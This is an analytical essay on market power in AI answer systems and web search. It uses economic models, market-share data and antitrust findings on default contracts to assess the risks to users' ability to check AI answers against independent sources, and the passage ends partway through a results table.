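# Market power over AI knowledge infrastructure and the risks it poses to epistemic independence

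## What AI knowledge infrastructure is and what it means to depend on it

An AI answer system is a chatbot, assistant or AI search feature that replies to a question directly instead of only listing sources. Examples are ChatGPT and the AI summary that Google puts above many of its search results. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, makes much the same distinction in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* between traditional search, which returns a ranked list of links, and GenAI search, which returns an answer in ordinary language.

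AI knowledge infrastructure consists of the layers behind each answer an AI system gives, which the user mostly doesn't see. They are the original sources, the web index (the stored, searchable record of web pages), the user-side data (records of what people searched, saw and clicked), the model that writes the text, and the app or device that delivers it. A few companies own large parts of this infrastructure. Competition law has long dealt with firms in that position, mainly because they can overcharge customers or shut out rivals. When the product is knowledge, a further worry is that people may lose the ability to check what a system tells them.

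### One question, layer by layer

Suppose that in August 2026 someone asks an assistant on their phone whether SpaceX, the rocket company, trades on the stock market. The right answer is yes, because the company has recently sold shares to the public.

The first decision is which assistant a device opens when the user presses a button or speaks. Apple makes that decision for iPhones, while Google and the phone's manufacturer settle it between them for Android phones. The user can usually install another assistant, but the default (the service a device or app uses unless the user changes it) is already installed.

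Next, the assistant's developer adds standing instructions that the user doesn't see and decides whether the system will search the web. If it doesn't search, the model answers from its training, which covers only text from before a cutoff date. A model whose training data ended in March 2026 could confidently tell the user that SpaceX is a private company, even if it had since gone public. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) explains that training breaks text down into statistical relationships across billions of parameters, and that no practical method can trace an output back to a particular document. It also points out that one company may train a model, another fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) and a third deploy it, so the answer could be attributed to any of the three.

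Systems with web access also base answers on documents retrieved at the time of the question, which is usually called grounding. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to a web index and reads some of the ranked pages it gets back. Whoever runs the index controls which pages it holds and how they are ranked, which depends partly on user-side data. The assistant's developer controls how the queries are worded and which results are used. The two may be the same company, as with Google, which has its own phone software, assistant, model, index and click records.

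Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, stress that training and retrieval are separate pipelines, and that either can change without the user noticing. Their main example is Reddit, whose share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025. Outside analysts spent weeks trying to explain the drop. One popular explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, which left them with the top 10 or 20. The analytics firm Semrush doubted that this explained the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI may have rebalanced its sources on purpose. In August 2026 Reddit's share fell again, from an average of 3.83% to 0.52%, and again OpenAI gave no reason. Citation counts can't show whether the answers got worse, but hundreds of millions of people were using a system whose sources had shifted, and almost none of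 them could have known.

At the far end is the original source. Its publisher decides what the page states, whether it is behind a paywall and whether AI companies' crawlers may read it. An assistant can get the SpaceX question wrong because its source is out of date. Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Klonick and DiResta report that it appears not to have updated any articles since April 24, 2026, so months later it still described SpaceX as a company yet to sell shares. One analysis they cite estimated that links to Grokipedia appeared in roughly 356,000 citations across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. An assistant with a good model and a working search tool could retrieve the outdated page and repeat its claim, and a careful user who opened the citation would find the same claim there.

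Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, describes the developers' role as a form of editorial control. Its *Chatbots as a Source of Information?* lists the means: training data, the sources a system can reach, standing instructions, safety rules, and the retrieval and ranking of documents. ALIA also states that users can no longer link a statement to a specific source. That is too strong for the many systems that show citations, although a list of links leaves out everything the system did not select.

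### Market power and epistemic independence

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or set terms without losing enough customers to make this unprofitable. Many AI answer systems have a free version, so price is a poor guide to their suppliers' market power and quality matters more. A supplier with market power could let its answers become less careful, or fill them with advertising, and still keep most of its users. "Gatekeeper" is a narrower, legal term for a firm that the European Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) as controlling an important route between businesses and users. Designation depends largely on size and reach, so a firm can be a gatekeeper even if no court has found that it has market power.

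Both terms describe firms, whereas epistemic independence is a user's ability to check a claim against a source that shares neither the errors nor the controller of the first. A second source can meet one of these conditions without the other. If the user checks the SpaceX answer with another company's chatbot, and that chatbot retrieves the same frozen encyclopedia page, the error is repeated even though the controller is different. If the user instead compares Google's chatbot with Google's search summary, the comparison may well reveal a mistake in one of them, but Google could decide to change both.

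Independence is separate from accuracy. Suppose a system answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Someone who relies on it alone ends up with five false beliefs and no way to tell which five. If they add a second source that is also right 95% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the first system's, the two will disagree on an average of 9.5 questions in a hundred (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and those disagreements will flag 4.75 of the first system's five errors. If the second source copies the first, it will flag none of them, however accurate both are. A less accurate source can still help if its errors are independent. One that is right only 80% of the time will flag four of the five errors on average, but will also raise 19 false alarms.

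Those false alarms suggest a reason to trust a sufficiently accurate system without checking it. Checking takes time, and a person who checks against worse sources may abandon correct beliefs. I think this reasoning is often right for one person with one ordinary question, but it is weaker once the system can change. A good record up to last month is weak evidence about today's answers if the developer has since altered the instructions or the sources, and a user with no other source of information has nothing to compare those answers with. High accuracy can also make people less watchful. ALIA warns of automation bias, the tendency to put too much trust in an automated system's output, which lets the remaining errors go unnoticed.

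People can be epistemically independent without being self-sufficient. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) notes that no individual can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. The philosopher John Hardwig's classic 1985 paper on epistemic dependence argued that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word without having the expert's evidence. A patient who asks for a second opinion still relies on testimony, and probably doesn't fully understand either doctor's reasoning. But the second doctor may not have made the same mistake and doesn't answer to the first. The concern about AI answer systems is that they could stand between people and most of their experts at once, so that the second opinion comes through the same channel as the first.

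### The scenario and how far it has come

The scenario is that a few AI systems are the first and usually the last source that most people consult. This could be true even if the systems were accurate, their owners had no malicious intent, and newspapers and encyclopedias still existed. It depends on how many people use AI, whether they consult it first, and whether they then look anywhere else. Surveys from 2026 give rather different results for each.

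AI answers already reach most people in the United States, mainly through search. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they come across AI search summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. Seeing a summary doesn't necessarily mean using it, and in an earlier Pew survey, from February, six in ten adults said they read them.

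Fewer people go to a chatbot on purpose. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), which reports the February survey, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily. About four in ten use them to search for information, and only 13% for news. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults and Gemini about a quarter, while Claude and Grok each reach around one in ten or fewer. Roughly seven in ten of those who don't use chatbots say they are unlikely to start in the next 12 months.

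The best figures on whether people start with AI concern news, and they are low. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) finds that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. When a story is breaking, 1% turn to a chatbot first, against 36% who go to a news organisation they prefer and 28% who go to a search engine, according to the 2025 Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) finds that 8% said they had asked chatbots about the elections.

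Figures in other countries are similar. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news across several dozen markets had grown from 7% to 10% in a year, and that 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Older routes to news reached several times as many people, with social media and video networks at 54%, television at 52% and news organisations' own sites and apps at 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), which covers the same research. People who use chatbots for news also tend to be keen news followers who already have plenty of other sources.

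However, the scenario is probably weakest for news, because people have habits and loyalties there that they don't have when they want to know how a tax rule works or whether two medicines can be taken together. The gap between four in ten and 13% in Gottfried and colleagues' figures also suggests this. There is much less survey evidence on where people start and stop looking for answers to such practical questions, so I can only guess that dependence there is well above the news figures.

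Whether people stop at the AI answer is harder to measure. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. But only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to roughly four in ten of those users. Those who do click are also more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. These findings are self-reported. Evidence from browsing records is less reassuring, at least for search summaries. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that in March 2025 people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who didn't, though some of that difference may come from the kinds of question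 that bring up a summary.

*People Aren't Leaving Google For AI* (Southern, 2026) cites an estimate by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. This multi-homing, the use of several competing services side by side, counts against the scenario, but less than it seems to, because people who use both services in the same month don't necessarily check one against the other on the same question. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults use search engines for news at least occasionally, and that many of them do so to verify a story or find out more about it. But search has changed, and someone who checks a chatbot's claim on Google may now read a second AI answer at the top of the page. Some checking now happens within the chatbot itself. A third of those who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute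 that they ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is.

So the scenario does not describe the United States in 2026, or the wider set of countries in the Reuters Institute's survey. AI summaries in search engines have come closest to it, though few people chose them; they appeared in the search engines people were already using. In Pew's August survey, 76% of adults under 30 saw such summaries often, compared with 33% of those 65 and older, according to Plainspoke's news digest *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026).

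### Three conditions for keeping independence

Even if the scenario came true in full, people could in principle keep their epistemic independence. They would need several suppliers that make different errors, have different controllers, and are open to outside checks.

When there are several suppliers, a dissatisfied user can switch, and each supplier has a reason to worry about losing that user. By itself, this does little for the person asking about SpaceX. If three competing assistants all retrieve the frozen encyclopedia page, they will all repeat its error, and their agreement will make it more convincing. The assistants' errors therefore need to differ, which depends as much on whether they share training data, indexes and sources as on the number of brands. Different parties also need to control each layer where a single decision could change the answers. Two assistants from rival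 companies that rent the same index are both subject to whoever controls that index.

When AI assistants disagree, the user knows that something is wrong but may not know which answer to believe, and most users will never compare assistants anyway. With enough access, researchers, journalists, regulators and rival firms can test the systems on many questions and trace failures to a cause. Wikipedia gives outsiders generous access, since every edit and every dispute over an edit is public. With AI answer systems, outsiders can so far do only part of this work. In August 2026, an analytics company noticed within days that Reddit had nearly vanished from ChatGPT's citations, and it could date the start of the decline to August 8, the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries. Only OpenAI could say whether that change was the cause.

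## Why AI markets may support only a few leading suppliers

Developers spend heavily to train an AI model, then comparatively little on each answer it gives. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) cost about $100 million, that models then in development would cost about $1 billion, and that a training run might cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports these figures and an academic estimate that training costs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year.

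Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each answer costs one cent to produce. A firm that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of 2 cents per answer, and a firm that sells a trillion has an average cost of 1.1 cents. The larger firm can profitably charge 1.5 cents, a price at which the smaller one would lose money. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

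The advantage shrinks as the cost per answer rises. At 10 cents per answer, the same two firms would have average costs of 11 and 10.1 cents, a gap of 8%. The cost per answer is rising for some AI work, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents call a model many times to finish one task. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that agents use so many more tokens (the word fragments by which developers meter use) that the cost of a task can rise even while the price per token falls. A short factual question uses far fewer tokens, so scale probably matters more for answering questions than for running agents.

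### How many firms can cover the fixed cost

More than one firm can survive in a market with economies of scale, because people want different things from an assistant and will pay somewhat more for one that suits them. The economist Steven Salop published a standard model of this trade-off in 1979. In it, $L$ users are spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1, where position represents taste, and $n$ firms place their products at equal distances around it. Each user buys one product, which is worth $t$ less to them for each unit of distance from their own taste, so a large $t$ means that tastes differ strongly. Each firm pays a fixed cost $F$ plus $c$ per user.

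A firm that charges $p_i$ while its neighbours charge $p$ attracts $L(p - p_i + t/n)/t$ users. If it raises its price, it earns more from each user but loses those at the edges of its territory. Maximising its profit, and then setting all prices equal, gives $p = c + t/n$. Each firm serves $L/n$ users at a margin of $t/n$, so its profit is $tL/n^2 - F$. New firms enter until that profit reaches zero, which happens at

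$$n = \sqrt{\frac{tL}{F}}$$

With 100 million users, $t$ at $40 a year and a fixed cost of $10 million a year, the market supports 20 firms, each with a margin of $2 per user. If the fixed cost rises a hundredfold, to $1 billion, while the number of users rises fourfold, to 400 million, the number of viable firms falls from 20 to 4, since $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$. Each remaining firm earns a margin of $10 per user, all of which goes toward the larger fixed cost.

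In this model, the number of firms stays the same only if the market grows as fast as the fixed cost. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that sessions on six leading chatbots grew 37% in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). If fixed costs were still growing 2.4-fold a year and nothing else changed, the number of viable firms would fall by about a quarter annually. This is only a rough guide, because sessions measure use rather than users' value to a supplier, and the training-cost figure comes from an earlier period.

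In Salop's model, free entry produces twice as many firms as would minimise the sum of fixed costs and users' losses from settling for a product that doesn't quite suit them. By that measure, some of the firms are wasteful duplication. But the measure gives no value to having a second supplier to check the first against, so the number of firms it treats as efficient may still be too low for epistemic independence.

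### When firms compete by spending on quality

So far $F$ has been set by technology. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton asked what happens when firms choose it. If users readily move to a better product, and a firm can improve its product by spending more on research or advertising, a bigger market makes that spending more worthwhile. If the market doubles and the leading firms respond by doubling their training budgets, $L/F$ stays the same, and so does the number of firms the market can support. Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, larger markets could be much less concentrated, but where they advertised heavily, concentration stayed high even in the largest markets.

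His argument applies to AI only if buyers care a lot about quality and quality comes mainly from fixed spending. The second condition is plausible, since the OECD puts capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025 and a forecast $660 billion in 2026, although that money also pays for the computers that produce answers.

Evidence on the first is mixed. The best comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many firms' models, and checked many of its findings against data from Microsoft's cloud service. As prices fell, buyers moved to more capable models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later version of the study, which found that the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30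 to 0.44 during 2025. However, most buyers did not choose the most capable models. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Sutton's mechanism should therefore keep the number of frontier suppliers low without preventing many firms from selling models that are good enough for simpler work.

Question-answering probably belongs to both groups. A good but unexceptional model can report a company's founding date if it retrieves the right page, but weighing conflicting medical studies takes a model closer to the best.

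### The user-data feedback loop

A popular service also collects more data from its users, which its owner can use to improve the service and attract more users. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi argue that this loop and economies of scale helped a few firms dominate search, social networks and online shopping, and that the loop could do the same in AI.

The strength of the loop depends on how quickly extra data stop being useful. Suppose a search engine is estimating which of two pages people prefer for a query, and opinion is almost evenly split. The standard error of its estimate is 5 percentage points after 100 clicks, 0.5 after 10,000, and 0.05 after a million. A leader with a million clicks therefore gains almost nothing over a rival with 10,000. But if the same hundredfold difference in traffic gives the leader 1,000 clicks on a rare query and the rival 10, their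 standard errors are about 1.6 and 16 points. A large service can therefore keep a real advantage on unusual or new queries even if returns diminish steeply on every query. A US court accepted this point in its 2024 ruling against Google.

Studies of actual firms mostly find diminishing returns to data. Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as the company accumulated a longer history for a product, but by less and less, and that having more products in the same category made little difference. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) found that changes in how long large search engines kept their search logs had little effect on the accuracy of results. These findings are somewhat encouraging for smaller rivals, although a search engine that discards old logs still collects an enormous number of new ones.

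It is less clear how the loop works for a chatbot. Most of what a model knows comes from text that other people wrote, much of it on the public web, and a model can apply what it learns from one conversation to many others. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, judged the effect of user data to be minor compared with the economies of scale in training, but noted that OpenAI collected conversations and might use them to improve its models. Users' ratings, corrections and follow-up questions show a developer which answers users found unsatisfactory. An AI answer system that searches the web also draws on the click records behind the search index, where the rare-query advantage applies in full.

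Customers can also learn from using a model in ways that favor its supplier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a two-period economic model in which a business adapts an incumbent's AI model to its needs and gains know-how that doesn't transfer to an entrant's model. A low fee or greater openness in the first period encourages this early use, which makes the incumbent harder to displace in the second. Cheap or open access therefore isn't always a sign that a market will stay competitive. The incumbent's advantage is weaker if it publishes enough about its model for the business to reuse its own data and tests elsewhere.

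Recent history doesn't suggest that the loop is overwhelming. ChatGPT had by far the most chatbot users in 2025, and presumably the most conversations to learn from, yet its share of web visits fell sharply over the following year. But Google's Gemini gained the most, and Google has more search data than any other company.

### Market shares in 2026

Similarweb publishes the most widely quoted figures for consumer assistants. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* gives Similarweb's estimates of each main chatbot website's share of visits in spring 2026. The usual way to combine such shares into one number is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It ranges from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

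| Assistant | Share of web visits (%) | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 53.7 | 2,884 |
| Gemini | 26.7 | 713 |
| Claude | just under 8 | about 64 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 16 |
| Grok | about 3 | about 9 |
| Copilot | under 2 | under 4 |
| Perplexity | under 2 | under 4 |
| **HHI** | | **about 3,690** |

US merger guidelines from 2023 treat any market with a concentration index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. An index of 3,690 is equivalent to a market of 2.7 equal-sized firms. The same source's figures for a year earlier give about 6,120, or 1.6 firms, so the index fell a long way in twelve months. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes most of ChatGPT's lost share to Gemini, whose owner, Google, already had a search engine and a phone operating system. It also reports that visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly flat while the market grew.

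ChatGPT's share appears larger when phone apps are included. Graphite, which combined website and app sessions, put it at more than 81% in September 2026, or 61.35 billion sessions out of 76 billion. That would make the HHI at least 6,600. The two estimates cover different months and different lists of chatbots, but the apps are probably the main reason for the gap, since Similarweb also found that ChatGPT was retaining users better in its app than on the web. Someone who opens the app ten times a day adds ten sessions to Graphite's total but none to a count of website visits.

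Neither figure covers the AI summaries in Google's search results, which more Americans see than use any chatbot. Web visits also miss assistants such as Meta AI when people use them inside another app. If the market included everything that answers questions, Google's share would be much larger and ChatGPT's much smaller, but nobody has reliable figures for those shares. Graphite's report used to compare search engines with the part of chatbot use that resembles search, but the November 2026 edition dropped the comparison as no longer reliable, according to Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

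Businesses that buy direct access to models have more suppliers to choose from. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the HHI for this market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to nearly five. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. OpenRouter's figures are unusually detailed, but they come from customers who signed up to a service that makes switching easy. The OECD says market share data are hard to obtain, and no comparable count for late 2026 covers the direct sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

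Web search is far more concentrated than either. The 2024 US ruling put Google's share of general search queries at 89.2% in 2020, which alone implies an HHI above 7,900. Stucke and Ezrachi note that Google still dominated in 2024 despite the billions Microsoft had put into Bing. Query share leaves out the searches that chatbots run themselves, and it doesn't measure how many independent web indexes exist, since several smaller search engines show results from Google or Microsoft. More recent Similarweb estimates, reported in *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026), show that unpaid search results sent those sites 28 times as many visits as chatbots did in September 2026. But chatbots often answer without sending the user to another site, so comparing visits understates how many questions they handle.

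### Natural monopoly and its critics

In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. Training costs were high and rising, one model could serve many industries with small changes, and specialised chips and engineers were scarce. They thought a single producer would be cheapest for society, because several firms training similar models duplicate each other's costs. But they thought such a producer would need regulation similar to a utility's. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

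Abbott and Marar, legal scholars at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, dispute the part of this argument that concerns data. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, they say that developers can scrape public text, license private collections or generate synthetic data, and that having the right data for a task matters more than having the most. They also object to calling every cost of entry a barrier. They count a cost as a barrier only if it keeps firms out and thereby leaves consumers worse off than they would be under some intervention to remove it.

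*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) disputes the wider assumption that digital markets settle into permanent monopolies. Nokia and BlackBerry, for example, looked unbeatable until the iPhone and Android arrived. Barnett also argues that partnerships with large technology companies make it easier for AI developers to enter the market, because they give developers money and computing power and usually leave them free to work with several partners.

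Barnett's history shows that leaders can fall, but not that markets become less concentrated when they do. After Nokia and BlackBerry declined, two companies controlled nearly all smartphone operating systems. Disruption can also take a long time to restore choice, as in web search, which Google has led for more than two decades.

Since 2023, though, the market for models has mostly developed as the sceptics expected. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier argument, Korinek and Vipra (2024) calculated that users would prefer the top-ranked model to the second in only about 55% of comparisons. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. They still expected economies of scale to push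 the market towards concentration later.

New developers have continued to enter the market. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, though developers typically stayed in that group for only a few months. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of firms and groups creating models almost doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85. But most of the newcomers released open-weight models, and the number of developers selling closed models barely changed. This is close to Vipra and Korinek's prediction of a market with many developers behind the leader, except that there are several leaders instead of one.

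Prices have fallen enormously, although how far depends on what is held constant. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the performance of the best models of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper by late 2025. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which covers the whole range of models, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Du finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but sees no clear trend for flagship models. Flagship models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. These findings again suggest that competition is weaker at the top, although a flagship model in 2026 is a much better product than one in 2023.

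Low prices can also mean that suppliers are selling below cost to win customers they hope to charge more later. Vipra and Korinek raised that possibility in 2023, and it is still hard to rule out because companies offer free chatbots. Even if today's prices cover the cost of running the models, they may not cover the cost of training the next one. In that case, some suppliers will have to leave the market, merge or find a richer partner.

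Multi-homing should make it easier for a newcomer to win its first customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. However, most of those firms sent more than 90% of their use to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on them. Similarweb's data suggest that consumers are moving between services but also becoming more attached to the ones they choose. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. Anthropic attracted them with almost no paid traffic, which is encouraging for other challengers, although the next one will have to win over people who are more settled.

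Software can multi-home for the user. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose "judge" models that assess what other models are good at, and "routers" that send each question to the most suitable one. Several of them work at Martian, a company that develops routers. A router would help a specialist model reach users who had never heard of it. It would also add another layer, with its own owner, between users and models. Users could compare different models' answers to a question only if the router showed more than one.

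Open-weight models limit what a closed supplier can charge, because anyone with suitable computers can run them and no one can withdraw a copy already downloaded. In late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the best closed models, so they compete strongly for any task that a slightly older model can do, including a great many everyday questions. In Demirer and colleagues' data, they cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability but accounted for less than 30% of tokens. If that price gap held throughout the market, 30% of tokens would bring in only about 4% of revenue, so widespread use of open models may do little to pay for training the next generation of them. Open models also come without a web index, so a new firm that downloads one still has to find or rent a search service for current facts.

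Distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs, is a cheap way for followers to catch up. A developer has the stronger model answer a large set of questions, discards the answers that fail some check and trains its own model on the rest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them containing worked reasoning from its R1 model, to train much smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, more than a leading open model over four times its size. At $10 per million tokens, 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $80,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. DeepSeek's results count against the doubt Vipra and Korinek expressed in 2023 that distillation would get followers very far. They based it on early research, which had found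 that imitators copied the style of ChatGPT's answers without acquiring the ability behind them.

In Salop's terms, distillation lowers $F$ for everyone except the leaders, which raises the number of firms that can survive behind them. It can't produce a leader, because some firm has to train the stronger model first. That firm has reason to hide its model's reasoning, forbid rivals from training on its outputs, or keep its best model for selected customers. The copied answers also include the stronger model's mistakes. Ten suppliers that all trained on one model's answers could compete fiercely on price and still give a user who consulted all ten the same wrong answer.

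## How defaults and device access keep users with one supplier

Even in a market with several good suppliers, many people will use only the one that their phone or browser opens first. How many do so depends on how easily they can change the default, whether they know there is one, and what they believe about the alternatives. The best evidence comes from web search, because a long US antitrust case produced detailed findings about Google's contracts and researchers have paid people to try a rival.

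### The findings in United States v. Google

In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Both sides have appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes his findings at length. The brief is one party's account, but it says Google does not challenge the central findings about distribution and scale as clearly erroneous.

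Google handled 89% of US general search queries, while Bing, in second place, handled 6%. On mobile devices, Google's share was nearly 95%. Most people type a query into the browser's address bar or a search box on the phone's home screen, and the company that makes the browser or phone chooses the default search engine that receives it. Users can change the default, but Judge Mehta found that they rarely do and that many don't know there is one.

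Google paid other companies to make its search engine the default. From 2005 it gave Apple a share of its search advertising revenue for making Google the only default search engine in the Safari browser. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked for the option of choosing another default while keeping the revenue share, and Google refused. Android manufacturers could license Google's app store for free, but only if they put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstalled its Chrome browser. Separate revenue-sharing deals stopped them from preinstalling rival search services. In 2021 Google paid its distributors $26.3 billion, almost four times its other search costs combined. Apple received $20 billion in 2022.

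These contracts covered the places where Americans entered about half of their queries, and this is the half of the market that Mehta found Google had foreclosed. Another 20% of queries came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. The 50% figure measures how much of the market rivals could not reach through the best channel, not how much they would have won, since many of those users would have picked Google anyway. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars to the D.C. Circuit* lists the measurement of foreclosure among the questions the appeal depends on.

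Mehta also found that losing these queries kept rivals weak. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. A rival with fewer queries has less data to learn from and shows fewer ads, so it has less money to bid for the next default contract. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised enough capital to build its own web index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It shut down within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it couldn't get good distribution. Google's payments also gave Apple a reason not to launch its own search engine.

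Could a determined rival simply have offered Apple more? Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars (2026), in a brief supporting the government, argue that it usually can't, drawing on a 1982 article by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Suppose Google earns $M$ if it keeps a default. If the rival wins it, Google earns $D_G$ and the rival earns $D_R$. Google will then pay up to $M - D_G$ to keep the default, while the rival will pay at most $D_R$. Google wins the bidding if

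$$M > D_G + D_R$$

which means that a monopolist wins whenever it earns more than two competitors would earn between them. If those three profits were $30 billion, $18 billion and $7 billion, Google would pay up to $12 billion and the rival only $7 billion. Competition usually lowers combined profits, because some of the money goes to advertisers or users instead. The argument fails if the rival can earn much more from each user than Google does, or if its investors will accept years of losses, which is not far-fetched for an AI company.

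### What happens when people try the alternative

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on why people stay with Google. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited US desktop users from the survey platform Prolific, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's criteria and kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of participants did most of their searches on Google.

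In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned Google users to groups. People in one group had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% chose Bing. The researchers offered others money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to make the same choice without pay. An offer of $10 persuaded 58% to switch, and 33% of those who switched then kept Bing. So about 19% of the people offered $10 chose Bing in the end, compared with 1.2% of those who had to choose without trying it. In an exit survey, two-thirds of those who had chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected.

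In another group, participants were offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and then heard nothing more about it. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked why, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Defaults therefore keep some people with a search engine they don't want, but also lead others to try one they end up liking.

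For some of the people trying Bing, the extension quietly reversed the order of the unpaid results on each page. Users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That change is too small to distinguish from chance, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. Google's internal experiments had likewise suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. These findings cast doubt on the idea that users will keep AI answer systems accurate by leaving those that make mistakes. Errors in a fluent answer may also be harder to notice than badly ordered links.

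Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the US desktop market. In simplified form, let $\varphi$ be the share of users who never reconsider their default, $c$ the cost of switching, and $q$ the quality that users believe Bing has relative to Google. $S(q)$ is the share of attentive users who would choose Bing if switching cost nothing. Among people whose browser starts with Google, Bing's share is then

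$$s = (1-\varphi)\,S(q-c)$$

They estimate that $\varphi$ is 34% and $c$ is less than a cent per two weeks of use. A choice screen, which makes users pick a search engine when they install the browser, removes the effects of $\varphi$ and $c$ but doesn't change $q$. In Chrome, it raises Bing's share only from 1.3% to 2.7%. If Chrome users also knew Bing's true quality, 18% would choose it. If Bing were Chrome's default instead, the inattentive 34% would stay with it, along with 18% of the other 66%, for a total of 46%.

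The results for the whole desktop market, including users of Microsoft's Edge browser, are as follows.

| Scenario | Google's share (%) | Gain per user per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present situation | 88.9 | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6 | $0.07 |
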